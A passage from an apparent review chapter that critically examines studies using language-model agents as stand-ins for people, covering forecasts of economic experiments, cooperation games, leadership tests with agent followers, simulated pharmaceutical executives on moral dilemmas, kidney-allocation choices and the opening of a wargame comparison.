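The strongest recent results come from a study that simulated no participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers register before they run an experiment and asked how large each effect would be. This is observer mode with a harder question, since the model has to give a number instead of choosing between three sentences. For example, models had to predict how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would add to the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something.

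To avoid contamination, Vivalt gave the models no internet access and tested each one only on results made public after its training data ended. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample but recalled some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because of earlier disclosures, so the screening was necessary.

The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised experiments. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people. The table compares errors on those 21 papers using the average squared error, which gives large errors much more weight.

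| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of a forecaster who knew only the average effect in the other papers. Some of the remaining error came from the experiments themselves, which measure effects imprecisely. Where Vivalt could estimate this measurement noise, it accounted for nearly two fifths of the model's squared error.

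The forecasts also exaggerated effects less than before. When two of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts differed by one unit, the reported effects differed by about 0.86 units on average, so the forecasts were somewhat too spread out but far from four times too large. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also useful. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

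These results probably slightly overstate how well the models predict. Vivalt chose experiments with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Most of the 14,103 questions drawn from the original plans had no clear counterpart in the finished papers and were excluded.

Even so, the study makes a good case for asking a model what an economic experiment will find before paying for it. It does not show that an agent playing a taxpayer, let alone a president, behaves like a real one. A model predicting an experiment's results can draw on similar experiments in its training data, but there are none for nuclear crises.

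### From cooperation games to policy cases

The simulated participants discussed so far mostly decided alone, but Sreedhar and colleagues studied cooperation, where the outcome depends on what others do. They began with the public goods game, in which each player receives some money, often $20, and decides how much to put into a shared pot. In their four-player version, the organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each dollar contributed yields $1.60 for the group but returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

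The players were agents built on GPT-4o mini, each with its own memory and plans. They could move between rooms and talk. They reproduced the direction of several human results but not the size. People contribute about 6 percentage points more of their money when others can see what they give. The agents contributed about 60% of theirs in public and 35% in private, a difference of 25 points.

The game's name also affected contributions. In a human experiment, people contributed 60% when told it was the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when told it was the "Taxation Game". In the first round of a longer version, the agents contributed 75% and 30%. The agents exaggerated the effect of openness about fourfold and the effect of the name a little more than twofold, so no single correction factor would fix both.

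The researchers borrowed a treatment from a different cooperation game to test whether the agents were just repeating published results. Agents that read phrases such as "we are family" contributed about 65%, compared with 30% for agents that read phrases about personal profit. The effect went in the same direction as it had for people in the other game, although nobody had tested these phrases in this one.

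Sreedhar and colleagues then moved from games to rules and habits outside the laboratory. They studied a teacher's rules on late homework and whether shoppers return their carts, which are modest cases for a paper whose title mentions informing policy decisions.

In the classroom case, three simulated students faced a teacher who accepted late work freely, took off 10% a day or refused it altogether. Some also had an exam or an especially hard assignment. The researchers ran each combination five times. With everyone in one room, no student suggested cheating. When the researchers added a separate room where the teacher could not hear them, students suggested it most often under the strictest rule combined with both an exam and a hard assignment, and never under the lenient rule. This pattern is plausible and might be a useful warning to teachers. But the human evidence for it is anecdotes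 from university staff, so we can't tell whether the simulated rate of cheating is close to the real one.

In the shopping case, the researchers expected shoppers with a child to return their carts less often, but agents told only that they had a child usually returned them anyway. Returns fell after they rewrote the prompt to say that the child was five months old. In both cases, the researchers changed the simulation until the behaviour they expected appeared. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that if every new case needs its own adjustment, researchers will only get the results they already expect. They hope that private communication and clearly stated stakes will be useful in many settings, but a government considering an untried policy would have no known result to compare with the simulation, so it could not tell which details were still missing.

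## Testing human leaders with simulated followers

A few researchers have studied how well people lead by putting them in charge of teams of LLM agents. In the studies described so far, researchers measured the agents' choices, so they had to ask whether people would have chosen the same way. Here the agents are part of the test, like actors who play patients in medical exams. An actor doesn't have to be ill, but does have to give students the same chance to show their skill as a real patient would.

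Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether agents can stand in for human followers. The most convincing way to find out who leads well is to watch the same person lead several teams, but this is expensive and hard to schedule. Their test with human followers cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers, while the version with agents cost $23 and ran automatically.

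### The group task

The task is a version of the hidden profile problem, which psychologists have long used to study group decisions. Each member knows some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the answer only by pooling them. In one puzzle, the team has to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it, with five possible answers to each question. Each member receives eight clues, half of them private. Some clues rule out an answer, while others are useless, such as the fact that one species migrates to find food.

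Weidmann and colleagues added a leader to the usual task. The leader can text all three followers, who can reply only to the leader. The leader has to find out what the followers know, leave enough time for both questions and make the final decision. Sometimes several answers fit the clues, so the leader divides 100 points among the options according to how likely each seems. The closer these numbers are to the correct ones, the higher the team's score.

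The table shows typical answers from a good leader (one standard deviation above average) and a weak leader (one below) when the clues leave A and E equally likely. The last row adds up the gaps between each answer and the correct one, as a simple measure of error.

| Option | Correct answer | Good leader | Weak leader | Pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
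| C | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 33 | 18 | 20 |
| Total error | 0 | 34 | 108 | 120 |

The weak leader does little better than someone who has never spoken to the team.

### Separating the leader from the team

A leader who happens to get three clever followers will look better than one who doesn't. The researchers therefore randomly assigned each leader to six groups of human followers. Luck with followers tends to even out across the groups, so a leader's average score estimates their effect on a team.

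That effect includes skills that have little to do with leadership, such as typing quickly in a timed chat. Before the group tasks, the leaders took tests of typing, general reasoning and solving similar puzzles alone with all the clues. The researchers used these "hard skills" to predict each group's score and treated the remainder as the leader's own contribution:

Group score = γ × (leader's hard skills) + remainder

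Leader's contribution = average remainder over the leader's six groups

In an invented example, a leader's hard skills predict that the leader's six groups will score 0.4 standard deviations above average, but the groups score 0.9 above average. The leader's contribution is then 0.5 standard deviations.

The test with agents used the same calculation. GPT-4o agents replaced the three followers and received instructions similar to those given to people. The researchers wrote a separate set of equally difficult puzzles for each test, all new to avoid contamination. In all, 249 leaders took both tests a day or two apart. About half led people first and the rest led agents first, so that practice would not favour either test.

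Weidmann and colleagues preregistered three predictions: in both tests, leaders would matter equally, the same characteristics would predict success, and the same people would do well.

### The correlation of 0.81

Leaders mattered a great deal in both tests. Replacing an average leader with a good one improved a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after the adjustment for hard skills. Good leaders solved 53% of the problems correctly and weak leaders only 10%. Leaders who did well with agents also tended to do well with people:

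| Scores compared | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation | 95% interval for corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on the team | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Contribution after removing hard skills | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.81 |

The correction adjusts for measurement error. Six puzzles measure a leader's ability imprecisely, which lowers the raw correlation. The corrected figure estimates the correlation we would see if both tests were perfectly precise, so it is the better guide to whether they measure the same ability.

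An employer, however, would have only the imprecise scores. If scores are normally distributed, a raw correlation of 0.67 means that, of two leaders chosen at random, the one who did better with agents also did better with people about 73% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.67)/π), compared with 50% for guessing. The test is therefore useful for narrowing a long list of candidates, but a poor basis for rejecting someone on its own.

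The 0.69 figure may also overstate how much the tests with people and agents share beyond hard skills. The researchers measured those skills with short tests, including just three individual puzzles. Any puzzle-solving ability that these short tests missed would still raise a leader's scores with both.

### What successful leaders had in common

The same abilities predicted success in both tests. Better leaders scored higher on general reasoning, on recognising emotions in pictures of faces, and on an economic game about assigning workers to tasks. Gender, age, ethnicity and education made no clear difference.

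Weidmann and colleagues also analysed the conversations. For each measure, the next table shows how many standard deviations higher a leader's contribution was when the leader's team scored one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | With human followers | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Questions asked | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Use of "we" and "us" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
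| Positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Leaders who asked more questions and kept up a quick exchange tended to be more successful, but those who talked more did not. These results don't prove that asking more questions would improve a weak leader, since nobody randomly assigned leaders to do so. Together, the five measures explain only 14% of the differences between leaders when they lead people and 8% when they lead agents.

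Positive emotion was more strongly associated with success when the followers were human. We would expect this if encouragement motivates people but not language models. However, the difference between the two estimates is 0.13, with a standard error of roughly 0.09 if we treat them as independent, so it may be due to chance. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested a strategy.

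### Good tests do not need lifelike followers

The correlation means that leaders rank in much the same order whether they lead agents or human teams. The agents may still behave differently from human followers, and the correlation would be just as high if every leader scored 20 points more with agents than with people.

In 2015, PISA, the international survey of school students, measured teamwork by having students solve problems with scripted computer teammates. *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015* (Mustafić and Greiff, 2020) describes a comparison in which real students replaced the scripted teammates but still had to choose their replies from a fixed list. Among 386 students, performance did not differ significantly between the two versions, but students took more actions when their partner was human. This suggests that even crude simulated teammates can produce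 useful scores, though it doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent.

Groups made up entirely of agents handle hidden profile problems differently from human groups. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, asked one group of four to choose between three destinations in an emergency. The bridge to one of them looks usable, but one member knows that the river is just below it, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across three such problems, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23% of the time, and human groups 38.5%. But when individuals received all the facts at the start, agents chose correctly 73% of the time, and people 60%.

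The agents' weakness was getting facts into the discussion. On a larger set of 18 problems, making every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93%. In the leadership test, a human leader asks the questions that agents fail to ask one another, which is probably why agents work well enough as followers. The correlation of 0.81 does not show that an agent could also replace the leader.

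Agents also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each participant's agent the answer that person had held before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the agent groups, depending on the model's reasoning setting. About a fifth of the people in the full sample never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did. Leaders of real teams have to notice silent members and draw them in, a skill that is hard to test with followers who almost always speak.

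### How far the validation reaches

Few comparisons between agents and people are as direct as the one by Weidmann and colleagues. Random assignment separates the leader's effect from the luck of getting good followers. The outcome is a score on a problem with a correct answer, rather than an impression of who seemed like a leader. The same 249 people led both teams of people and teams of agents, so differences between two samples cannot explain the result, as they could when researchers compared simulated subjects with Milgram's 40 men.

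But everyone in these teams wants the same thing, so no follower gains by hiding a clue, and a wrong answer about the fish hurts nobody. A leader in a crisis may have to overrule a frightened adviser or choose who will bear a loss. Wargames that compare people with models come closer to such decisions. The researchers also built all the agents on one model and did not try to reproduce the variety of human followers.

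Weidmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet linked scores on the agent test to success at work. Such evidence exists for a similar test with human teams. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, found that people who managed randomly assigned teams well in the laboratory had received more promotions in their real jobs. In a separate study of retail managers, a one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality was associated with 25% higher annual sales per store. The correlation between the two leadership tests makes a similar link plausible for the agent test, but an employer would want it measured.

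### Giving people a difficult team

Simulated colleagues could also replace the written scenarios on which much leadership research relies. Becker, de Jong and colleagues argue in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (*The Leadership Quarterly*, 2026) that a live conversation is more realistic. Participants have to respond to what a simulated boss or subordinate does, and researchers can record participants' behavior as well as what they say they would do.

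In one of the article's three experiments, 191 people spent five minutes supervising "Charlie", an AI subordinate who had to write a social media post. Charlie cooperated in one condition and avoided effort and resisted instructions in the other. Supervisors of the resistant version trusted it 1.36 points less on a five-point scale and rated its performance 0.57 points lower, although they knew that Charlie was an AI and that their ratings affected its "pay". The claim that interaction is more realistic is reasonable, but none of the experiments compared the conversation with a written scenario or a human subordinate, so they don't test it.

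Agents also need careful instructions to play difficult team members. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, ran simulated teams of three to nine agents with goals that included negotiating a disagreement. The conversations consisted mostly of suggestions, information and agreement, with little disagreement or tension. Becker and colleagues recommend detailed examples and pilot tests for hostile roles. They also warn that companies may change their models without notice, so two people who take the same test a few months apart could face teammates that behave differently.

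Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, found a more reliable way to produce conflict. A single model wrote the messages of all three AI teammates and could keep a disagreement going until the human participant had shown how they dealt with it. The researchers recruited 188 people. When the model steered towards conflict, 85% of the conversations contained enough evidence to score the person's skill at resolving conflict. Teammates that acted independently produced significantly less evidence.

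Globerson and colleagues had a model play participants with a set level of skill and checked whether the test recovered that level. This shows that the scoring can detect differences built into a simulated participant. They did not test whether people who handled this conflict well also did so in human teams, so there is no equivalent of the 0.81 for leading a team in conflict.

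## Moral dilemmas: simulated chief executives and healthcare decisions

Leaders sometimes have to decide who will bear a loss, but the tests with simulated followers did not include such decisions. Psychologists study them with sacrificial dilemmas, in which people judge whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one.

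Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, cite work in which the correlation between a language model's answers to moral questions and average human answers reached 0.95. But we can learn little about any particular leader from an average, so they tried to imitate 181 real chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, a group that researchers can rarely recruit.

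### Turning speeches into moral profiles

The researchers began with 25 executives and collected video interviews, news articles and annual reports from 2000 to 2025. They had 80 videos, 154 articles and eight reports for one executive, but only six videos, five articles and no reports for another.

The researchers interpreted this material using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They used software to score the language of each document from 0 to 10 on each foundation, then combined the scores into a profile of each executive.

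The profiles describe how executives talk in public, which may differ from what they believe. The head of a drug company, for example, will probably talk about patients' suffering regardless of personal belief. Scores also varied widely within one person's documents. On harm, the 25 executives' median scores ranged from 5.41 to 7.36, while scores for the first executive listed ranged from 3.18 to 8.72 across documents.

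The researchers then wrote four persona prompts for each executive and gave them to a model from OpenAI. One contained only the executive's age, gender, education and career. Another let the model search the collected texts. A third gave it the moral scores and the demographic details, and the last combined the scores with the texts.

### A test that favoured one version

Each persona filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks, for instance, how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to a moral judgement and whether all children need to learn respect for authority. The table shows the correlations, across the 25 executives, between the personas' answers and the scores that the software had calculated from the executives' texts.

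| Foundation | Demographics | Texts | Scores and demographics | Scores and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Purity | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that a psychological theory makes personas more faithful than text or demographics alone, and that raw text adds noise. But the third version had a large advantage because its prompt contained the numbers the researchers checked its answers against, so a correlation of 0.60 mostly shows that the model could follow instructions.

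The prompt for the text-only personas also named the theory and explained what the questionnaire measures, but it did not include the scores. These personas' low correlations may mean that they imitated the executives badly, or that the model picked up something in the speeches that the software missed. Finding out would require the executives' own answers to the questionnaire, which the researchers did not collect.

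The weak result for authority may be due to chance. With only 25 personas, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.27 to 0.80, and the interval for 0.18 runs from about −0.23 to 0.54. Matching the order of the executives is easier than matching their scores. Even in the best version, questionnaire scores differed from the original profiles by an average of 0.79 to 1.99 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the foundation.

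### Six dilemmas, five runs

For the final phase, the researchers expanded the sample to 181 executives and used the version with scores and demographics. In each of six dilemmas, the personas rated an action from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 6 (absolutely acceptable). The actions included pulling the trolley lever, pushing a very large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, killing a healthy hospital visitor to give organs to five patients, and throwing someone out of an overloaded lifeboat.

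The other two scenarios fit the definition of a sacrificial dilemma less well. In one, a firefighter must choose between saving one child and saving five adults, and in the other, a border guard must decide whether to admit refugees when doing so could provoke a deadly attack on the guard's country. The researchers averaged all six ratings, so a persona's score mixes rather different moral questions.

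The human benchmark was a 2015 study by Crone and Laham with 307 participants. People who cared more about harm or purity tended to find the sacrifices less acceptable. If the personas worked as intended, those with higher harm scores on the questionnaire should have objected more too.

Garzon-Vico and colleagues tried two prompts and ran each five times. One told the personas to consider a single foundation at a time, and the other let them draw on all five. The next table shows the regression coefficients for harm and purity. The human coefficient for harm, −0.25, means that when a person's harm score was one standard deviation higher, their acceptance of the sacrifices was a quarter of a standard deviation lower, holding the other foundations constant.

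| Foundation and prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, one at a time | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Harm, all five | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| Purity, one at a time | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Purity, all five | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

In the first run, the personas that cared more about harm were more willing to cause it, a statistically significant result. A researcher who stopped after that run could have published the opposite of the human finding. Garzon-Vico and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs and recommend averaging over several. They suggest that some of this variation may resemble how people's moral judgements change from one occasion to the next.

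They also prefer the prompt with all five foundations because its coefficients moved less, but those coefficients were close to zero. With that prompt, the five foundations together explained between 0.3% and 1.5% of the variation in the ratings. Five sets of random numbers would explain about 2.8% on average in a sample of 181 (5/180). So there is no sign that the personas' moral profiles affected their decisions on the dilemmas.

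One possible reason is that the model answered the dilemmas without seeing the moral scores. According to the article, this phase used the version with scores, but the printed instructions for the dilemmas mention only demographic details and a search of the executive's documents. The researchers may have used different instructions from those printed.

### When no significant difference means little

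Garzon-Vico and colleagues nevertheless report "strong structural alignment" between people and the personas given the all-foundations prompt. Their main evidence is a comparison of how each moral foundation correlated with acceptance of the sacrifices in the two groups. The correlations differed significantly for only one of the five foundations, concern about harm (−0.21 among people, 0.00 among the personas).

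That is a weak test, because the human correlations on those four foundations are themselves close to zero, ranging from −0.16 to 0.04. If 181 personas had rated the dilemmas at random, their correlations would have been about zero, and they too would have differed significantly from people only on harm.

The true difference can also be large when the measured one is not statistically significant, as in the comparison with Milgram's 40 men. With the other prompt, the correlation for purity was −0.07 among the personas and −0.16 among people, a gap of 0.09 with a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.28. To show that personas and people match, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a gap that large.

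The same caution applies to the finding that the personas were less sensitive to harm than people. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.026, and the researchers did not correct for testing five foundations. The usual simple correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.01.

### Do executives think like this?

Garzon-Vico and colleagues interpret the weaker aversion to harm as a "CEO flavor". They regard the difference from ordinary people as realistic, citing research suggesting that executives often reason about outcomes in a calculating, impersonal way. This explanation is possible, but their data cannot support it because the human participants were not executives. The gap could have arisen because the personas were imitating chief executives or because they were language models.

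The finding is also a poor measure of calculating thought. A weak correlation means that personas with high and low harm scores gave similar ratings, not that they readily accepted harm. The average rating was 2.99, almost exactly "slightly unacceptable", whereas we would expect leaders who thought mainly about outcomes to approve of sacrificing one person to save five.

The prompt may have influenced that average. It included a sample answer whose six ratings averaged 3.17, and most personas' averages were close to that. The standard deviation of the averages was about 0.3, so most personas' six ratings summed to within two points of the same total. This leaves little variation for the personas' moral profiles to explain.

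The choice of model also affects the answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two OpenAI models by asking each for advice 1,000 times on two of the same dilemmas. GPT-4o recommended pulling the trolley lever in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini in 99.2%. For pushing the man off the footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Neither model was playing an executive, so a researcher who had built the personas on o1-mini might have attributed utilitarian answers to the executive role when they came from the model.

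A more convincing test would give the same model personas of nurses or teachers. If their ratings depended just as little on their moral profiles, the executives' jobs could not be the explanation. Changing the persona may have no effect, since persona prompts also failed to change models' behaviour in a wargame described in the next section.

### Complements to human participants

Garzon-Vico and colleagues present the personas as a way to complement, rather than replace, human participants in studies of people who are hard to reach. They suggest placing simulated executives in crises or negotiations. They point out that personas do not get tired, can explain every answer and are not under pressure to give socially acceptable ones.

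The last advantage is doubtful. Executives choose their public words with their reputation in mind, so a profile based on those words reflects the pressure to sound acceptable. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. The method could still help researchers find confusing questions before a rare interview with a real executive, but only the interview would provide evidence of what the executive thinks.

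The researchers also acknowledge a risk of contamination, since the model had almost certainly seen some of the executives' interviews and articles during training. They suggest using models whose training data is public and disguising information about particular leaders.

### Imitating people without asking them

These 181 personas imitate real people, whereas most of those discussed so far were fictional, like Payne's President Alpha, or consisted of little more than a name. Garzon-Vico and colleagues kept the executives anonymous, but do not mention asking for their consent or having an ethics committee review the study.

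Researchers have a reasonable case for simulating the executives without asking their permission. The executives made their statements in public as heads of companies, and researchers have long analysed such statements to estimate leaders' personalities. The published results cover only the group, so nobody can look up how a particular executive's persona answered a dilemma such as whether to kill a hospital visitor for organs.

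But unlike an analysis of someone's speeches, a persona produces statements that the person never made. A reader who knew whom it imitated might take its answers as evidence of that person's character, even though the study gives no reason to think the answers are accurate. Removing the name gives limited protection when a prompt contains someone's age, education and career, since few people have led a drug company and specialists could probably recognise some of them.

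The uses the researchers propose would increase the risk. A company could rehearse a negotiation against an imitation of a rival's chief executive, or a journalist could ask the imitation about a scandal. Other researchers have built personas from material that people supplied themselves. In one project that Garzon-Vico and colleagues describe, 26 participants each recorded 50 streams of consciousness, and 25 of them judged the narratives a model wrote about them mostly or completely accurate.

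The researchers used simulation because executives are busy and many would refuse to take part. Even 20 executives who agreed to be simulated and answered the same questionnaire and dilemmas themselves would have given the study a human benchmark.

### Who should get the kidney?

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of medical decisions, has a more suitable human benchmark, because the people and the models answered the same questions and the models were not supposed to imitate a special group. It adapts scenarios from a 2024 study. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B drinks heavily, uses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which may have contributed to the disease.

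The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without an extended reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the scenario in ten separate sessions. The researchers had the published averages for people.

In the first experiment, participants read that Patient A had received the kidney because of Patient B's habit. Patient B had either continued the habit after the diagnosis or stopped. Participants then rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 to 5.

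| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models | Change if Patient B stopped, people | Change if Patient B stopped, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| The kidney disease | 3.94 | 3.76 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Not receiving the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

The models' answers were impressively close to people's on all three questions. They also reproduced a subtle pattern in which giving up the habit hardly reduced Patient B's responsibility for having had it but considerably reduced the responsibility for missing out on the kidney.

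In the second experiment, participants could give the kidney to either patient or have the decision made randomly. Patient B had now stopped the habit and had the same medical prospects as Patient A. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest chose a random decision. The models chose a random decision in 82.6% of their answers.

A health service that used these models to find out whether the public would give lower priority to patients with unhealthy habits would therefore have got the wrong answer. Checking the models on the responsibility questions first would have given it good reason to trust them.

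### How firm is the gap?

Hosseini and colleagues argue that models judge responsibility much as people do but do not act on those judgments. Their second experiment complicates the claim that the judgments are similar. The models again answered a question about responsibility, this time on a seven-point scale, and the experiment varied what Patient B had known about the health risks. The table's second column averages the models' answers over three versions: Patient B knew the risks, could easily have found out, or had no easy access to the information.

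| Statement | People | Models, average | Models, Patient B knew | Models, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Patient B was responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out would be Patient B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

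On average, the models held Patient B much less responsible for the kidney failure than people did. Most of this difference comes from the version in which Patient B had no access to information about the risks, which greatly affected the models' ratings but barely changed people's. When Patient B knew the risks, the models' ratings of responsibility were close to the human ones, yet the models still gave Patient A the kidney only 24.2% of the time. The models' decisions therefore do diverge from their judgements, but they agree closely with people about responsibility only in some circumstances.

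The format of the experiment increased the models' preference for chance. In the main experiment, each model answered many scenarios in a row in the same session. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. They were still the most common choice, but the gap between the models and humans, who chose randomly about 29% of the time, shrank by about a third.

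The wording of the third option mattered less. Five models chose it in 79.3% of cases when it was "decide randomly", in 73.5% when it was "flip a coin", and still in 59.1% when it was "decline to choose".

Not every model behaved this way. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to Patient A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people but chose Patient B about 20% of the time. Individual models also tended to repeat their answers. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of sessions, depending on the question, so answers from ten sessions with one model vary much less than answers from ten people.

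Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning that five configurations wrote before deciding. In 279 cases, a model rated Patient B as highly responsible but chose randomly, and in 97% of these its reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness. The researchers conclude that the models hold a stable principle rather than just avoiding a controversial answer. But they classified the reasoning mainly by keywords, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

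They also argue that safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because the models actively describe the alternative as unfair and randomise slightly more often when they reason for longer. But safety training could teach a model a principle as well as a habit of avoidance. As with the refusals in the simulated Milgram experiments, measuring how much the training contributes would require comparing the same model before and after it.

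The models are poor stand-ins for the public here, but they may not be reasoning badly. There is no consensus that doctors should penalise patients for their habits, and Hosseini and colleagues do not take a side. Moral competence and resemblance to people need separate tests. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked three leading models to list the considerations that a good analysis of each of 100 dilemmas should include. The lists covered 84 to 89% of what human experts had listed. A hospital might value such a model's advice even if most of its patients would choose differently.

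### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against better consequences. The researchers then compared versions of a model with and without chatbot training.

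The models were more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second kind, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. The two tendencies could also combine. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

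In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite decision. The effect of reversing the question was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media.

This could easily distort a study of simulated leaders. For example, a simulated chief executive might learn that a drug may be dangerous. If the prompt is "Do you recall the drug?", a model inclined to say "no" leaves it on sale. If the prompt is "Do you keep selling it?", the same inclination leads to a recall. Researchers can largely cancel this bias by asking both questions and averaging the answers. The omission bias would remain, since recalling the drug requires action under either wording.

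Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements no longer stand.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of the Llama 3.1 model. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is direct evidence, though from a single family of models, that ordinary chatbot training can make a model a worse stand-in for people. Newer models will not necessarily be better. *Large-scale moral machine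 experiment on large language models*, which tested 52 models on dilemmas for self-driving cars, reports that updates did not always bring their judgements closer to people's.

### Leaders who can look for another way

Most of these dilemmas also offer only two options, while a real executive would usually look for a third. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two alternatives to 307 dilemmas, one a compromise and the other a way of changing the problem. When people wrote these alternatives, human participants chose one of them 60.4% of the time and 15 models did so 41.0% of the time. When GPT-5 wrote them, the human rate barely changed, at 62.2%, but the models' rate doubled to 82.0%.

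The two sets of alternatives came from different dilemmas, which may explain some of this jump. Still, researchers who have a model write the alternatives for simulated leaders should check whether the leaders choose differently when people write them.

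## Crisis exercises played by both people and models

Wargames resemble a head of state's decisions in a crisis more closely than moral dilemmas do, and in a few of them researchers can compare language models with people who played the same game. The people and models read much the same briefing and choose from the same list of actions. Unlike the puzzles in the leadership test, these games have no correct answer, so researchers can only measure how similar the choices are.

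### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 107 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia. In 21 teams, the participants played the officials who advise the US president in a crisis set in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired at one of its helicopters. The president wants, in this order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

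The commander on the scene asks to switch on a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself. In the first move, each team recommends rules of engagement by selecting one or more of seven options. These include firing at nearby Chinese vessels, holding fire at all costs, and letting the system pick targets while a person decides whether to shoot. In the second move, the president has turned the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese fishermen. The team chooses from 14 responses, such as diplomacy, economic punishment, a draft or an attack.

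The researchers randomly varied three factors:

- In tests, the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time.
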